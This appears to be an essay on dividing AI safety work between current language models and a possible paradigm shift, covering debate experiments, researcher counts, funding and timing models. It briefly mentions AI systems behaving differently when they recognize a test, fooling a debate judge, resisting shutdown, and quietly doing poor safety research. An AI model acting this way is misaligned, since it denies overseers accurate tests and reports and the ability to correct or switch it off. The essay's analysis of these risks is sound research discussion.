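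Evaluations depend only on a system's behavior, so in principle they can still work when designs change. The image-labeling contest that AlexNet won in 2012 had begun two years earlier, when the leading entries didn't use deep neural networks. The existing test was enough to show that AlexNet was much better. Safety tests are less reliable, because a capable system may recognize a test and behave differently. Testers may also fail to look for an ability that no earlier system had.

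Researchers who study **oversight** look for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei first tested a version of this in 2018 with handwritten digits. The judge saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy was 89 percent when the debaters chose them, compared with 59 percent when they were random. Others have since tried debate with language models and real disputes, so the basic idea has remained usable through one large change in AI. A judge who can't follow the arguments of a much more capable system could still be fooled.

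The theory of agents aims to describe goals, choices and self-modification regardless of how an agent is built. If it succeeds, it should, almost by definition, still apply after a shift in AI techniques. So far it has produced more warnings than methods. MIRI researchers analyzed why an agent might resist being switched off about a decade before other researchers began testing language models for this. Google DeepMind has since examined whether apparent cases came from self-preservation or just from ambiguous instructions. The theory identified a problem worth testing for, but it hasn't given developers a solution they can use.

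### Where the people and money go now

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, twice its author's estimate for 2022. Another 500 work on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical subjects. The technical organizations in its table include 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in language model safety and 8 in the theory of agents. Most of the rest work on a mixture of subjects.

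These figures are rough estimates from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. The author gave each organization a single category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. A commenter noticed that the author had sharply raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

Arb Research gives much larger figures for some work because it includes the company teams that refine commercial models. It estimates that more than 500 people do this refinement, and that 100 to 200 work on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how models work internally. For eight lines of theoretical research, its estimates total 14 to 73 people, some of whom may be counted more than once. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but small errors could not explain such a large gap.

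The next researcher should not necessarily go into theory. Eight people work on the theory of agents, and the growth analysis lists another six under theoretical research, brain-like AI and provably safe AI. The next table treats these 14 as preparing for a paradigm shift and the remaining 590 as working on the current paradigm. Using the same values as before, it compares how much the next theorist would add with how much the next person working on current systems would add.

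| How much current work would carry over to a shift | If a shift has a 40% chance | If a shift has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 times as much | 5.3 times as much |
| 5% | 3.7 times as much | 1.6 times as much |
| 20% | 1.1 times as much | Half as much |

The best division depends more on how much current research would carry over after a shift than on the probability of a shift. If research on current systems would be useless afterward, the field badly needs theorists. If even a fifth of it would be useful, the 590 people doing it would contribute as much as 118 specialists, and the case for theory weakens or disappears. The past successes of debate and learning from human comparisons make zero carry-over implausible, but these examples may overstate the usual amount because people remember the ideas that lasted.

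Funding seems to favor current systems too. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites an analysis showing that 68 percent of the $28 million Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Evaluation methods should transfer fairly well to other systems, so this funding is somewhat less specific to language models than it may appear.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has expanded rapidly since then. According to Manifund (2026), it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025. Manifund also reports several large grants that don't appear in the public database, including $160 million to an organization called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. These figures don't show how much goes to preparing for a paradigm shift, but with so few theorists, it would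 be hard to spend a large share on them quickly.

### Whether preparing for a shift can wait

If a paradigm shift is needed, general AI will probably take longer, and more people will have time to work on aligning it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used similar reasoning in 2015 to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the following 50. Only people working today can help if AI arrives early, but many others can help if it arrives later.

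In his model, the chance that an extra year of work solves a problem is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before they need the solution. If p is the probability of each case and n is how relevant today's work will be to it, then:

value of early work / value of later work = (p early / p later) × (n early / n later) × (r later / r early)

Researchers at the institute estimated these numbers, with medians of 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so work on the early case was about three times as valuable even though that case was much less likely.

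Cotton-Barratt then considered a second model, in which work done now attracts more people later. If a 1 percent increase in past work leads to 1 percent more work at every future date, the value of extra work no longer depends on how long the field has to grow, but on how much work people have already done on each case. The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on the later case, which makes an extra year of work there count for less. But the later case was also much more likely, so work on it still came out about 1.5 times as valuable. He chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth was probably in between.

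The same reasoning applies if general AI would arrive in three years through the current paradigm or in 15 years through a shift. According to the growth analysis, the number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21 percent a year. If this continued, a field that starts with 600 people would do about 2,400 person-years of work in the next three years and about 52,000 in the next 15. Because about 21 times as much work could be done before the later case, today's researchers could reasonably concentrate on the early one.

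But that assumes people would switch to the later problem. If theorists remained 14 out of every 604 researchers, they would do only about 1,200 years of work over 15 years. People would probably switch if scaling stopped working, since they would no longer expect general AI to come from the current paradigm. They would still need experienced theorists to teach them, which is a good reason to train some now.

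Faster AI research also weakens the argument for waiting. If AI systems helped developers find the new paradigm in five years instead of 15, human researchers could do only about 5,000 person-years of work before then. That is about twice as much as in the three-year case, whereas 15 years would allow 21 times as much. Theorists, at their current share of the field, would do about 120 of those 5,000 person-years.

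More money might make up for some of the lost time. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of safety funding, which the article put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic did so in November. But donors can't quickly turn money into experienced researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now.

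AI systems could also do much of the alignment research. One person who replied to Ruthenis pointed out that well-aligned systems as capable as humans but 100 times faster could do more alignment work in a year than people have done so far. Another warned that faster research would also bring dangerous systems sooner, and saw no reason to expect safety to benefit more. The outcome depends on how much of the new capacity developers give to safety and whether people can check the results. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a plan to align a new kind of AI will work.

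Even people who expect a paradigm shift have a reason to work on aligning current systems if those systems will help design and align their successors. A model that does poor safety research without anyone noticing could leave people unprepared for the next paradigm. Methods for checking an AI's research are therefore especially valuable, because people would need them both before and after a shift.
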